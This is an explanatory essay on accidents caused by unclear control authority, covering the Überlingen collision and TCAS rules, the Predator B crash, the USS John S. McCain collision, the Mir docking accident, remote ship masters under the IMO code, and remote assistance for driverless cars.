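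The higher-level rules were no clearer. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets air travel standards, warned in one document that manoeuvres against an advisory must be avoided, but in another it left pilots free to use their best judgement and full authority in resolving a conflict. The manufacturer's pilots' guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control in its introduction, but later required pilots to follow an advisory that contradicted the controller. A 1998 European training leaflet did address this exact case, and recommended following the advisory. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports the investigators' concern that ICAO's ambiguity had led national regulators and manufacturers to interpret the rules differently. It also reports that Skyguide, which runs Swiss air traffic control,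 accepted criticism of its training and safety management.

Russia had a national rule for aircraft meeting at the same height. A pilot who saw the other aircraft on his left had to descend, and a pilot who saw it on his right had to climb. The Boeing was on the Tupolev's left, so the rule matched the controller's order to descend, and Ladkin suggests that the Tupolev's crew may have descended partly out of habit. The rule did not apply in Germany, but if both crews had followed it, the Boeing would have climbed, because the Tupolev was on its right, and the aircraft would have moved apart.

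### The near-collision over Japan in 2001

Seventeen months earlier, on 31 January 2001, a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 and a DC-10 from the same airline had almost collided over Japan. The *ACAS Bulletin* (2002) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, describes an encounter between a 747 and a DC-10 that is almost certainly this one, though it names neither the airline nor the date. Controllers had mistakenly cleared both aircraft to 37,000 feet. When the controller noticed, he tried to order the DC-10 to descend but mixed up the call signs, and the 747's pilot followed the order.

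TCAS then ordered the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's pilot could see the DC-10 and kept descending, since his airline's procedures at the time gave visual avoidance priority over TCAS advisories. The DC-10's pilot followed his advisory until the last moment, then stopped descending when he saw that the 747 was level with him and also going down. The 747's pilot made a violent escape manoeuvre that injured passengers and cabin crew. The 747 reportedly passed about ten metres below the DC-10.

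In both cases, one crew had begun to obey a controller's descent order when it received a climb advisory, and the other crew descended as its own advisory required. Over Japan, the controller intended the DC-10 to descend, which matched the advisories, and the conflict arose only because the wrong crew answered. Over Germany, the controller's order itself contradicted the advisories. A clear view was little help in the near-collision over Japan, where the 747's pilot had the DC-10 in sight but still descended alongside it.

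### Why obeying different authorities was worse

At Überlingen, either the controller's plan or the cockpit computers' first advisories would have worked. EUROCONTROL's simulations for the BFU showed that the advisories would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them accurately. The controller planned for the Tupolev to descend while the Boeing stayed level at 36,000 feet.

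| | Boeing follows TCAS and descends | Boeing keeps the controller's clearance and stays level |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs** | Safe separation | Tupolev passes above |
| **Tupolev follows the controller and descends** | Collision | Tupolev passes about 1,100 feet below |

Ladkin uses the bottom row to argue that TCAS helped cause the accident. Without the advisory, the Boeing would have had no reason to leave its altitude, and the Tupolev would have passed underneath. He puts the gap at about 600 feet, but the collision altitude implies about 1,100. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it also applies to the controller's order, since either safeguard would have been enough alone. If the controller had said nothing, the Tupolev's crew would have had only the advisory to go on and would probably have climbed.

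The top right-hand cell is safe only because the controller never asked the Boeing to move. When a controller gives orders to both aircraft, it can be dangerous for either crew to follow the controller while the other follows TCAS. In another of EUROCONTROL's cases, an Airbus A321 climbed past its assigned level towards a Boeing 737. The controller ordered the Airbus down and the Boeing up. Seconds later, with the Airbus 300 feet above the Boeing, TCAS ordered the Airbus up and the Boeing down. The Boeing's pilot switched to following TCAS, the Airbus pilot eventually obeyed the controller, and both descended. They passed less than two nautical miles apart horizontally and 100 feet apart vertically.

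Suppose that a controller and a computer have each made a workable plan, that the two plans are opposite, and that each crew independently follows the computer with probability a. The chance that the two crews follow different authorities is

2a(1 − a)

The chance that one of two crews obeys the controller while the other obeys the computer is zero if all crews obey the controller or all obey the computer, 50% if half obey each, and still 18% if nine in ten obey the computer. Persuading some pilots to follow advisories can therefore make this conflict more likely until nearly all do.

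With invented figures, let the risk of a collision be 1% if both crews follow the computer, 5% if both follow the controller, and 50% if they split. When 90% of crews follow the computer, the risk is

0.81 × 1% + 0.01 × 5% + 0.18 × 50% ≈ 10%

That is twice the risk of having everyone obey the less reliable authority. Following the computer is safer only when more than about 96% of crews do it. Most of the danger comes from crews following different rules, so it is safer for all of them to follow the second-best rule than to split between two good ones.

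However, two crews can follow the same rule and still collide. If both crews over Überlingen had obeyed the controller when he ordered an avoiding manoeuvre and TCAS otherwise, as many pilots might think sensible, they would still have collided. The controller had given an avoiding order only to the Tupolev, so it would have descended on his order while the Boeing descended on TCAS's. For a shared rule to work, both crews' orders must come from a source that has taken both aircraft into account, and each crew must be able to count on the other to follow the rule.

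The Boeing's pilots were on the same frequency as the Tupolev and could have heard the controller order it to descend. Even if they had realised that this was the aircraft on their display, they would not have known what to do, because staying level was right if the Tupolev obeyed the controller and descending was right if it obeyed its advisory. Only a rule that both crews were certain to follow could have resolved this uncertainty.

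### Should the controller or the computer come first?

One argument for following the controller is that TCAS's makers presented it as a backup, and a backup normally gives way to the main system. A controller also knows where each flight is supposed to go next and may know about aircraft that TCAS can't detect. Finally, aviation law has long left the last decision to the aircraft's commander, who may have good reasons to distrust a machine that doesn't explain its orders.

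Ladkin works out how an ideally rational commander in the Tupolev might have chosen to descend. The controller had reported traffic at two o'clock, where there was none. A commander who believed him would conclude that there were two aircraft to avoid, the Boeing he could see on his left and another he could not see on his right. Climbing might take him into the unseen aircraft, while he could hope to avoid the Boeing by eye. On this reasoning, a rule that always favoured the advisory would forbid a sensible choice. Ladkin says he is not claiming that the crew thought this way.

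The timing also makes it unlikely that they did. The false report came 17 seconds after the climb advisory, and the Tupolev had been descending throughout those 17 seconds. The report could explain why the crew kept descending, but not why they started. The problem Ladkin describes is still real, because a controller may one day order a crew away from an aircraft that their TCAS has not detected while the advisory sends them towards it.

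The case for following the computer is that an advisory normally appears only when the controller's methods have already failed or are about to. In a passage that the FAA reproduces, the German investigators argue that checking an advisory with the controller would defeat its purpose, because there might not be enough time left to manoeuvre. A controller's ordinary reliability is therefore a poor guide to how often he is right in the last 35 seconds before a possible collision, when he has probably overlooked something.

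The computer's information is also more current at that moment. EUROCONTROL explains that a controller's radar typically updated every four to ten seconds and gave altitude in steps of 100 feet, and that the altitude on the screen could lag a climbing or descending aircraft by as much as 500 feet. TCAS updates every second and, with a modern transponder, works in steps of 25 feet. It finds a solution and delivers it to both crews in less than a second, while the Zurich controller took almost eight seconds to give one order to one crew.

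A controller who hears of an advisory can stop giving orders, but TCAS doesn't receive the controller's instructions, so it will go on issuing advisories whatever he says. If the rule is that the controller gives way, someone who knows about the conflicting orders can at least carry it out.

### How the rule became "follow the advisory"

The German investigators asked ICAO to change its rules on 1 October 2002, three months after the collision and before they had finished their report. *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (Johnson, 2004) summarises their recommendation as requiring pilots to follow TCAS advisories even when a controller tells them otherwise. ICAO revised its operating procedures accordingly in 2003. Pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and they must never manoeuvre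 in the direction opposite to the advisory.

Ladkin thought it premature to require crews always to follow TCAS advisories. Mathematicians had proved the TCAS logic correct for two aircraft but not for every arrangement of three. In his example, aircraft A and B fly towards each other while C descends towards both. TCAS may order B to climb away from A and into the path of C, and in 2004 nobody had shown whether it would then resolve all three conflicts. He still recommended removing the contradictions in the guidance, at least region by region, so that any two crews who met would understand it the same way. The investigators disagreed with him about whether crews should always follow the advisory, but they also wanted crews to have one set of instructions.

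Johnson lists other recommendations the investigators made in 2004, including sending advisories automatically to controllers, practising them in simulators and rewording the manufacturer's guide. The automatic link would have told the Zurich controller about the advisories before he repeated his order. It might not always help, though. In one of EUROCONTROL's cases, an ATR 72 and a Boeing 737 were flying towards each other at 7,000 feet. The ATR's pilot followed his descend advisory and promptly reported it, but the controller immediately repeated his order for the 737 to descend as well. A controller who is busy resolving a conflict between two aircraft may not take in a message that changes his role in it.

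### Why pilots still disobey

EUROCONTROL was already preparing its bulletin when the Überlingen collision happened. The bulletin describes seven encounters, and in five of them a crew responded badly to an advisory. It was meant to persuade pilots to follow advisories, so these cases show why crews disobeyed but not how often they did.

In two of the five cases, pilots gave priority to the controller's order. The 737 that met the ATR 72 kept descending despite its advisory to climb, so the ATR's TCAS ordered a faster descent. That took the ATR down towards a third aircraft at 5,000 feet. If the 737 had climbed, it and the ATR would each have needed to move only about 300 feet.

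Pilots went against their advisories at least as often because they trusted their own eyes. The pilot of a small jet, a BAe 146, could see a Boeing 747 that had just left the same airport. The controller had told him that it was 1,000 feet above and climbing, but the altitudes were wrong because the controller had not allowed for the day's high air pressure. By then the 747 was descending to follow its own advisory, but its nose still pointed up, so it looked as though it was climbing. The BAe 146 pilot descended to pass beneath it, against his own advisory, and the two came within 100 feet vertically and half a nautical mile horizontally. At night, or high above the clouds, a pilot may have nothing to judge the other aircraft's height against. He may also be looking at the wrong aircraft.

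A third reason is that the advisory seems impossible to follow. On separate occasions, two Boeing 737s received climb advisories at 37,000 feet, the highest level their certificates allowed. One pilot decided that he couldn't climb and descended instead, towards an aircraft that was descending as TCAS had ordered. The other climbed only about 100 feet, but even that increased the separation. A pilot who can't obey should at least stay level, because the other crew is relying on him not to move in the same direction.

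### Later changes to the logic

TCAS is designed to reverse its advisories when a crew disobeys them. It did not do so over Überlingen, even though the aircraft were descending together and were no more than about 100 feet apart vertically when the final advisory came. Ladkin took this as proof that the conditions for a reversal were faulty, since two aircraft closing at 700 knots at the same height were obviously still in danger. The BFU reports that engineers had developed a change to the logic before the accident. In a simulation, the changed logic ordered a reversal that would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had followed it.

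TCAS version 7.1 later revised the reversal logic. A newer family of systems, ACAS X, developed under the FAA, replaces much of the hand-written logic with tables that computers calculate in advance. The tables account for both the likely movements of the two aircraft and the drawbacks of unnecessary alerts. The version for large airliners still orders pilots to climb or descend, so the rule of following the advisory also applies to it.

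Better reversals help the system cope with a crew that disobeys, but they can fail if that crew then decides to obey its original order. If the Tupolev had levelled off and begun to climb just as the Boeing received a reversal, both aircraft would have been climbing. Reversals therefore help only if the disobedient crew keeps disobeying its original order or follows the new one from its own computer.

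### What the rule does not cover

The rule settles only conflicts over height. TCAS never orders a turn, so a crew can obey a controller's turn and an advisory to climb at the same time. The rule also does not apply to the traffic advisory, which comes seconds before the resolution advisory. Between the two, the crew has only the controller's order, and a crew that obeys it may be moving the wrong way when the resolution advisory arrives, as the Tupolev's crew was.

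Other dangers can take precedence over a TCAS order. The Tupolev's manual gave the ground-proximity warning priority, and TCAS stops ordering manoeuvres below about 1,000 feet. Airlines could also fly an aircraft for up to ten days with a broken TCAS.

The largest gap concerns aircraft that never carried TCAS. From 2000, Europe required it in airliners with more than 30 seats or a take-off weight above 15,000 kilograms, and it planned to extend this in 2005 to aircraft with more than 19 seats or above 5,700 kilograms. TCAS can't detect an aircraft without a transponder. If the transponder doesn't report altitude, TCAS can show roughly where the aircraft is but can't order a manoeuvre to avoid it.

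A small aircraft with an altitude-reporting transponder triggers an advisory in the airliner, but its own pilot gets none. That pilot has only the controller's orders, and the controller may not know about the airliner's advisory. If the controller tells the small aircraft to descend just as the airliner gets a TCAS advisory to descend, both pilots will have followed the rules that apply to them, and only a reversed TCAS advisory or a last-second sighting will keep the aircraft apart.

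## Losing track of who has the controls

The crews over Überlingen received opposite orders, but nobody doubted that each aircraft's pilots were flying it. Who is in control can become unclear when a vehicle has several control stations or software that can steer it. A ground pilot may fly an aircraft from either of two desks, two sailors may share a warship's controls, and an onboard program may take over when the radio link fails. Control then has to pass between desks, people or software while the vehicle is moving.

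Three things have to agree whenever control is transferred: who has the right to steer under the rules or the latest order (entitlement), whose inputs the machine acts on (acceptance), and who each person thinks is steering (belief). In an ordinary car they can hardly disagree, because it has only one steering wheel and everyone can see whose hands are on it. With electronic controls, an order can change entitlement without affecting the machine, and a touch on a screen can change acceptance without anybody noticing.

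Suppose the crew behind the scout can steer it by radio, and the commander orders the next vehicle's crew to take over. The second crew has the authority to steer as soon as he gives the order, but the scout accepts commands only from the first vehicle until someone there releases control. If the first crew stops steering before then, everyone will think someone is steering the scout when nobody is.

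### The Predator B crash near Nogales

At 3:50 a.m. on 25 April 2006, a Predator B, an uncrewed aircraft with a 66-foot wingspan, crashed within 100 yards of a house near Nogales, Arizona. No one was injured. The aircraft belonged to US Customs and Border Protection. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, described the crash in a letter to the agency, *Safety Recommendation* (2007).

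A pilot who worked for the manufacturer was flying the aircraft from one of two nearly identical consoles in a ground station, while a border agent operated the camera from the other. Each console had a "condition lever". On the console controlling the aircraft, pushing the lever forward opened the engine's fuel valve, the middle position closed the valve and stopped the engine, and pulling it back turned the propeller blades edge-on to the wind. On the other console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris, and the middle position locked the setting. Camera operators therefore normally left the lever in the position that would stop the engine if their console took control.

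The pilot's right to be at the controls was in doubt before anything failed. The agency had approved this pilot to fly the Predator B only with an instructor in the control station, and the instructor was in a building across the ramp. The pilot had 519 hours on the older Predator A, which has no condition lever, and only 27 on the Predator B.

Then his console froze. He was still the pilot, but the aircraft no longer accepted his inputs. He telephoned the instructor, moved to the camera console and switched control to it. The checklist required him to match the second console's levers to the first before switching. He didn't consult it, and according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2007), he told investigators that he had not matched the controls because he was in a hurry. When the second console took over, its camera lever's resting position registered as a command to cut the fuel.

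The pilot now had control, but he could not tell whether the camera console had frozen too. He saw the aircraft losing height without knowing why. The console's main display was blank, because camera operators don't use engine data, and the alarm tone was the same for every fault. The NTSB concluded that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly recognised the problem.

Instead, he started the lost-link procedure, which handed control to the aircraft's own program. That would have been sensible if the console had stopped working. The program could not reopen the fuel valve, so the aircraft followed its route without an engine until it sank below the reach of the radio link. To save its battery, the aircraft switched off its transponder, and air traffic controllers lost track of it. The pilot did not tell them that it had left its reserved airspace.

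The NTSB named the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the instructor's absence as the probable cause, but also listed the unresolved console failures as a factor. The consoles had frozen nine times in three months, including twice that day before take-off, and staff usually just restarted them. They had dealt with the last failure before the flight by swapping the main processor boards between the two consoles. This could have moved the fault to the backup, so it was reasonable to suspect that the second console had frozen. The lever problem had also occurred before. In July 2004, the engine of a similar Coast Guard aircraft stopped after a switch between consoles, but its crew restarted it.

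### The steering on the *John S. McCain*

On 21 August 2017, the American destroyer *John S. McCain* was overtaking the tanker *Alnic MC* in the westbound lane of the Singapore Strait, according to the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019). The helmsman was handling both the steering and the throttles. Professional Mariner reports that the captain wanted two people on the controls so that nobody would be overwhelmed in the busy waterway. He ordered the helmsman to keep the steering and a second sailor to take the throttles at a neighbouring console, the lee helm.

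According to the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, the sailors then tried to transfer throttle control to the lee helm and accidentally transferred steering as well. They also unlinked the left and right throttles, which had been working as one.

| Stage | Entitled to steer | Station whose steering the ship accepted | What the helmsman believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the captain's order | Helmsman | Helm | He was steering |
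| After the order, before the transfer | Helmsman | Helm | He was steering |
| Just after the transfer | Helmsman | Lee helm | He was steering |
| When the ship stopped responding to him | Helmsman | Lee helm | The steering had failed |

During the transfer, acceptance no longer matched the other two facts, and the crew's attempt to explain the result made matters worse. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* concludes that steering was available throughout. The ship entered the tanker's path because the helmsman could not hold the course, the mismatched throttles produced uneven thrust on the two sides of the ship, and "after steering", a station in the stern, briefly turned the rudder sharply to port. The ships collided at 5:24 in the morning, about three minutes after the helmsman's report, according to GlobalSpec. Ten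 sailors died and 48 were injured.

The crew had good reason to suspect the transfer, so the first thing to check was which station had the steering. Suppose that steering gear fails once in 10,000 hours (600,000 minutes), and that one hurried throttle transfer in 100 also moves the steering by mistake. If the helm stops responding within a minute of a transfer, a mistake is then about 6,000 times as likely as a breakdown. These figures are invented, but a mistake would still be more likely if that ratio were a thousand times smaller.

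Nobody on the bridge of the USS McCain checked in time which station had control of the steering. According to The Maritime Executive's *USS McCain Collision Human Error Led to Loss of Helm*, the Navy found that officers and bridge crew did not question or pursue the report of lost steering. Several of them lacked basic knowledge of how to transfer control between stations, and the captain had ordered the unplanned change without clearly announcing it. The sailors might still have noticed someone else turning a physical steering wheel, but the controls were on touch screens. The NTSB said this design had made the operators' errors more likely, and in August 2019 the Navy announced it would return its destroyers to mechanical controls.

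### The collision with the Mir space station

On 25 June 1997, the commander of the Russian space station Mir was steering an uncrewed cargo craft, Progress M-34, towards the station by remote control when it struck the station's Spektr module. The module began to lose air, and the crew had to seal it off. Everyone involved knew who had the controls, and the craft accepted his commands throughout, but that was not enough to stop it.

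Progress craft normally docked automatically with a radar called Kurs, which Russia had to buy from Ukraine at rising prices. The backup was TORU, which let a cosmonaut inside Mir steer the craft with hand controllers and a television picture from its camera. Ground controllers in Moscow wanted to test whether TORU would work from much further away than usual. In a first test that March, the commander, Vasily Tsibliev, got no picture and had to look out of the windows to avoid a collision. *Collision in Space*, an analysis from a NASA human-factors laboratory, reports that the crew's guesses of how close the craft came ranged from 30 to 200 metres.

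Radar interference was one suspected cause of the missing picture, so Moscow had the radar switched off for the second test. This left the commander without measurements of distance and closing speed, and he had to judge both from the size of the station's image against a grid on his screen, with clouds moving in the background.

From far away, a viewer can tell little about closing speed from such a grid. The width of the image is inversely proportional to the distance. At three kilometres and the planned closing speed of 5 metres per second, the image grows by about 1.7% in ten seconds. At 6.5 metres per second, the estimated speed when the commander took over, it grows by about 2.2%, so he would have had to see a difference of half a percent in the image's size. At 400 metres, the same two speeds give 14% and 19%, which is much easier to see but leaves far less room to brake.

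According to *Collision in Space*, the commander began braking continuously about 250 metres away, a minute before impact, and the craft hit at about 3 metres per second. If he braked steadily, it averaged 4.2 metres per second over that minute, so it was travelling at about 5.3 when he began. At that rate of braking, it needed about 365 metres to stop, so he began some 20 seconds too late. The estimate is rough, because a ten-second error in the timing would put the stopping distance between about 300 and 530 metres. For a time, though, the commander probably believed he could still stop the craft when he no longer could.

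The people entitled to decide whether to continue the approach were also poorly placed to make that decision. Russian flight rules normally required a crew to abandon a docking if the radar failed more than a kilometre out, but Moscow had deliberately switched the radar off as part of the test. By the time of the collision, the crew was out of radio contact with Moscow. The commander could have broken off the approach himself, but his superiors had ordered it and told him to save fuel, and his pay depended partly on completing planned tasks.

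Investigators disagreed about how much of this was his fault. In *Valery Ryumin's Comments at the STS-86 FRR* (1997), Ryumin, a Russian space official, reported the findings of RSC Energia, the company in charge of Mir. The company mainly blamed the commander for braking late, failing to cancel the craft's sideways drift, and carrying on at 400 metres when he should have made the station safe. It admitted one mistake of its own, agreeing to leave the flight engineer out of the operation.

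The Stafford-Utkin Joint Commission's *International Space Station Phase 1 Program Joint Final Report* (1999), by American and Russian experts, found no single root cause. It listed factors including the missing range data, inadequate planning and safety review, fatigue, the lack of radio contact and the five and a half months since the crew's last docking practice. Its account is more convincing than the company's, which describes what the commander did wrong but not why a trained pilot would do it. The Spokesman-Review reported that Tsibliev also told American reporters his navigational displays were not giving him data.

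In simulations after the accident, some cosmonauts who attempted a similar docking missed the target or hit the station, which suggests that the task was unreasonably hard. But many of those simulations gave the craft a badly displaced centre of mass, which it probably did not have. Other simulations showed that different final manoeuvres, or in some cases no manoeuvre at all, would have avoided the collision.

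### Keeping the three facts together

Pilots who share a cockpit pass control with a short spoken exchange. The pilot giving up the controls says "you have control", the other answers "I have control", and the first repeats "you have control". The answer is a readback, and the final phrase confirms that the first pilot heard it. The exchange takes about three seconds and keeps both pilots' beliefs about who has control consistent with who is entitled to it.

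Saying who has the controls doesn't change which controls the machine responds to. On the *John S. McCain*, the helmsman could have said "I have steering" and the lee helmsman "I have throttles", as the captain had ordered, and the ship would still have been taking its steering from the lee helm. The exchange is much more useful if each person then moves a control slightly and confirms that the vehicle responds. The pilot near Nogales had no second pilot to do this with, although his checklist called for a pilot at each console. The agency's procedures also provided for an avionics technician to help, and one was present, but the pilot didn't ask him.

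Matching the two stations' controls before a transfer prevents the new station from sending unintended orders, but someone has to remember to do it, usually when something else has just gone wrong. If a pilot has moved the levers of the old console after it froze to see whether it responds, the levers no longer show what the aircraft is doing, and copying their positions would send it more unintended orders. The aircraft's own report of its settings is a safer source.

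A display of which station has control would have shown the destroyer's bridge crew what they needed to know, provided that they looked at it and understood it. The display also has to get its information from the vehicle, because a frozen console may go on showing that it is in control, much as the scout's radio can go on sending a heartbeat after its sensors have failed. Near Nogales, the warnings competed with several others on a crowded screen, so the NTSB asked for separate signals, ranked by urgency, for a stopped engine and a frozen console.

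The strongest remedy is for the machine to block a transfer when the two stations' controls don't match. Engineers proposed this after the Predator crash, but in 2007 the NTSB still couldn't evaluate the change because the agency and the manufacturer had not released the details. But pilots usually switch consoles because one has failed, and a system that waits for the failed console to match the working one could leave nobody flying. Designers therefore tend to provide an override, which people use in emergencies, when mistakes are most likely. The destroyer had a safeguard against transferring steering control by accident, but the crew was using a backup manual mode that removed it.

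Another design allows the transfer but ignores each lever on the new console until the pilot moves it to match the current setting. With this design, the Predator's fuel valve would have stayed open. But the lever would have been in the cut-off position while the engine was running, and a pilot who trusted the lever might have tried to restart an engine that had never stopped.

None of this would have given Mir's commander the distance to the station. The Joint Commission recommended against routine approaches of this kind without range and closing-speed data, and against experimental ones out of contact with the ground. It also wanted the flight engineer to support the commander in every manual docking. A second person can notice a missed step or excessive speed, but must also know who has control.

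### Who is master when the crew is ashore

All these remedies assume that the rules make clear who is entitled to control. At sea this has traditionally been simple because the master, the legal term for a ship's captain, is on board. On a remotely operated ship, the master may not be aboard. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted its first code for such ships in May 2026. The IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) describes the code as a test of rules that are to become binding later.

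The voluntary International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code) covers cargo ships and took effect on 1 July 2026. The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. In the IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, several delegations call that timetable unrealistic and suggest 2036. *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Friedman, 2026), a legal analysis of the draft, notes that the code excludes warships, so it would not apply to a destroyer like the *John S. McCain*.

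Under the code, the master always keeps overall responsibility for the ship, even when not on board. A master can therefore sit in a remote operations centre, an office ashore from which people monitor or steer ships. The committee also allowed the country where a ship is registered to treat such a centre as directly associated with the ship's bridge. This appears to place the people ashore in the ship's existing order of command, under the master. How well prepared they must be remains open, because national authorities may consider existing training and watchkeeping standards when they assign roles in a centre but do not have to.

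A master ashore may be responsible for a ship while a colleague at the next desk steers it, and software may take over from both. The committee decided that the code needed no separate provisions on delegating the master's tasks "at this stage". Friedman adds that the draft leaves it unclear whether people must run a remote centre or whether its systems could communicate with the ship without them. If they could, the master might be the only person responsible for a transfer of control made by software.

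The IMO's announcement doesn't settle whether one master may be responsible for several ships at once. The commercial case for it is strong, because most voyages are uneventful. If each ship needs the master's full attention 2% of the time, independently of the others, then with three ships, two or more will need it at once for about two minutes a day on average, and with ten ships, for about 23 minutes. Assuming independence is optimistic, because ships in the same strait meet the same fog, and a fault in the centre's network would affect every ship it controls. Without rules on delegation, it is unclear who would be entitled to act for the ship that has to wait.

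Disagreements between ship and shore are likely, because the code also applies to ships with people on board, and the draft that Friedman examined required a minimum crew. Suppose two engineers on a cargo ship see a fishing boat ahead and want to turn, but the master ashore orders them to hold course. The master remains responsible, which seems to mean that the engineers must obey. Remote staff who only advise a driverless car raise a different problem, because the car's software still controls the steering.

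The engineers may be right, since the master sees only what the cameras and the link show him. If they switch to manual steering, the ship will respond to them, but the master is still entitled to control it and may believe that he does. He may also have just agreed by radio that the fishing boat will pass on the side the engineers want to turn towards. Letting the people aboard take over whenever they see danger could then cause the collision, as happened over Überlingen when two flight crews followed different authorities.

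Until the IMO adopts a rule, the owner could use each ship's procedures to settle who has the controls. The procedures could name one master, list the dangers in which people aboard may take the controls without asking, and require the ship to notify the remote centre automatically when they do. That notice will not arrive if the link is down, so the master also needs to know in advance what the crew will do then. Some delegations asked for a careful assessment of the roles of the master and the remote centre during the trial period, which the committee plans to start designing in December 2026.

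## Remote staff, driverless cars and emergency crews

Software drives a driverless taxi, which has no master on board or ashore. When the software can't interpret what is ahead, it sends questions to a remote crew in an office, who answer them. Companies call this remote assistance. It reverses the roles of the scout and its crew, because the machine has to decide what to do when a person sends a short message or doesn't reply.

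In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven American companies how they run remote assistance. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) wrote that the driverless truck maker's remote staff only advise, and that the truck follows a suggestion only when it finds a safe way to do so. Five other companies described much the same design. Tesla's staff also advise, but in rare cases they may drive the car themselves.

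### How a car gets help

Waymo, which had more than 3,000 driverless taxis in six American cities, gave the most detailed description of the process. The software sends a request when a situation is ambiguous, even if it could confidently proceed. A matching system passes the request to an available assistant trained in that type of question. The assistant replies with information or a suggested path, and the software decides whether to use it. The assistant then returns to a general pool and may next help a car in another city.

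Waymo's assistants don't watch any car continuously. The company says they answer requests in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the software resolves most requests itself before anyone answers. Their tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a way round an obstacle. A separate American team deals with collisions and the police. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica, an assistant in Michigan phoned the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb.

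At Motional, another taxi company, the car stops and sends its question with a proposed plan. An assistant can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get past a blocked pick-up area. In 2022, about 90% of these exchanges concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% in 2026. Motional gave only these shares, which don't show whether its cars ask for help less often overall.

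Tesla's letter lists more direct powers. Its staff can nudge a car forwards or backwards, restart its systems or change its destination. If all of that fails, they can take the controls, but only if the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less and its software grants them access. The software then limits them to 10 miles an hour. Tesla says remote driving lets staff move a car stuck in a bad place at once, without waiting for a police officer or a Tesla employee to reach it.

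The speed limit matters because of the delay on the link. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report Senator Edward J. Markey's office published after the letters, most one-way delays at the companies that gave figures are between 100 and 300 milliseconds. If the picture takes 300 milliseconds to reach the assistant and the command to brake takes as long to return, the car travels 2.7 metres during those delays at 10 miles an hour and 9.4 metres at 35. The assistant's reaction time adds to both distances. Tesla gave no figure for its link.

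Delay does less harm when remote staff only advise the car, because the software still brakes for a cyclist while it waits for an answer. Waymo relies on this argument when it calls its cars fully autonomous. But it has also built a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road, which a trained assistant could use to prompt the car to creep forward at 2 miles an hour with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo says that nobody has used the tool outside training. Even a one-word answer from an assistant can set a car moving, just as a steering command can. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that what companies call their staff is irrelevant, and that regulators should ask whether the car and remote crew are acceptably safe together.

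### A wrong answer about a school bus

Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop for a school bus that is loading on an undivided road. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody in it met one in Austin. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account based partly on video, events went as follows:

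1. The bus stopped with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo car, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop for it.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo software sent its remote crew the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, this time on the Waymo car's side of the road.
5. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No".
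6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

Nobody was hurt. The software had behaved correctly until the fifth step, and the wrong answer turned a lawful stop into an offence.

Five weeks later, Waymo told Markey that its software rejects unsafe paths suggested by assistants. It described a car that waited because a cyclist was about to enter the path an assistant had proposed. The software can check that kind of advice because sensors can detect a cyclist. It had no such check on the answer about the bus. The road ahead was clear, and the danger was a child who might step into it. The software had sent the question to an assistant because it could not determine what the lights meant.

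Markey's office asks whether the assistant lacked an American driving licence or saw an outdated picture. Neither looks likely. The assistants without American licences work in the Philippines, and this one was in Michigan. The bus stood still with its arms out throughout the exchange, so a picture several seconds old would have shown the same thing. The wording of the question put to the assistant is a more likely explanation. "No" would be correct if the vehicle was not a school bus or if its signals were off, and the cars driving past may have suggested that they were off. The investigators have not yet said what the assistant saw or determined a probable cause.

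A more cautious rule for using the answer would also have helped. Suppose the software gave a 70% chance that the bus was loading, and that assistants wrongly answer "No" for one loading bus in 100 but correctly answer "No" for nearly every other vehicle. After a "No", the chance that the bus is loading falls to

(0.7 × 0.01) ÷ (0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.99) ≈ 2.3%

If passing a loading bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting another half minute, the car should wait whenever the chance that the bus is loading is above about 0.1%. A single "No" would justify driving on only if assistants wrongly gave that answer for fewer than about one in 2,300 loading buses. The software could ask a second assistant, but the same unclear picture might mislead both. It could also wait for the stop arms to fold.

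Austin's school district had reported 19 such offences by November 2025. On 10 December, Waymo told the regulator that it was recalling 3,067 cars to update their software. Another Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Austin on 25 March 2026, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. Markey had asked the companies to describe every crash or near miss in which remote staff played a part. Motional said it had none, while Waymo withheld the information as commercially confidential.

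### How many cars one assistant can serve

An assistant who answers well still has to be free when the question arrives. Researchers on human control of robots call the number of vehicles that one person can handle the fan-out. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich calculated it from two quantities: neglect time (NT), which is how long a vehicle works acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT), which is how long the person needs to help it:

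FO = NT / IT + 1

The 1 stands for the vehicle receiving help. Waymo (2026) reported having about 70 assistants on duty at any time for its 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant. Whether that is enough depends on how often the cars need help, the one figure all seven companies refused to publish.

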